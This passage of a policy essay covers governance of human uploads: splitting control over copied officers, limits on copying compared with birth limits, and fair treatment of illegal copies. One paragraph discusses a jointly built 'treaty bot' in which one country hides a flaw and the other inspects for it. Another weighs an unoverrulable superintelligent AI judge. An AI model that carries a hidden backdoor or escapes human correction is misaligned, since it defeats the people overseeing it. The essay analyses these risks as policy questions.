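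A single country could adapt this by having the government, the opposition and the courts each choose some of its officers. The law could also limit how many officers were copied from any one person. A ruler would then need the cooperation of several groups with different loyalties.

Joint control would still depend on each group being able to check the others' files. Bostrom and Shulman note that if two countries together build a "treaty bot", an artificial mind designed to enforce agreements, the less skilled country might miss a flaw the other has hidden in it. They suggest letting the less skilled country design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, though this fails if the less skilled country can't build a capable enough bot. With uploads, the weaker group could choose the originals and keep its own copies of their files for comparison.

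*3. Uploading* argues against trusting human uploads with greatly enhanced abilities, because humans with great power so often abuse it. It proposes a legal system run by a superintelligent AI that cares only about others. That would remove the risk of disloyal officers, but people would need to be very sure of the AI's motives, because nobody could overrule it.

### Limits on copying and limits on having children

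Shulman and Bostrom propose testing limits on copying by asking whether people would accept the same limits for humans who could reproduce as easily. They imagine parents who can pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably respond with bonds or quotas, since a few people who had thousands of babies they couldn't support could bankrupt any welfare system. If humans could produce adult duplicates, countries would also change their constitutions to stop people from using them to win elections.

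The test supports strict limits on mass copying, but not equally strict limits on a person's first copy. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. Enforcing a limit on copying would not involve anyone's body, but copying might be an upload's only way to have a family. Schwitzgebel describes a range of possibilities between copying an adult and raising a digital infant whose features blend those of two parents. A fair law would let everyone have something like an ordinary family.

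Bonds also look worse for a first child. Few people would accept a law that charged poor parents $7,000 for permission to have a baby. A fairer law could allow every upload a few free copies and require bonds only for additional ones, up to a fixed limit. Uploads could not sell their allowances, because otherwise Oskar could buy them from people who needed the money.

Some people would make copies illegally. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a country might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody gains by making them. But Oskar's six million copies would have done nothing wrong. Neither had the many children born outside China's birth quotas, yet China denied them household registration, which kept some of them out of school. The state could delay the copies' votes and make Oskar pay for their upkeep, but it should not erase them or deny them votes permanently.
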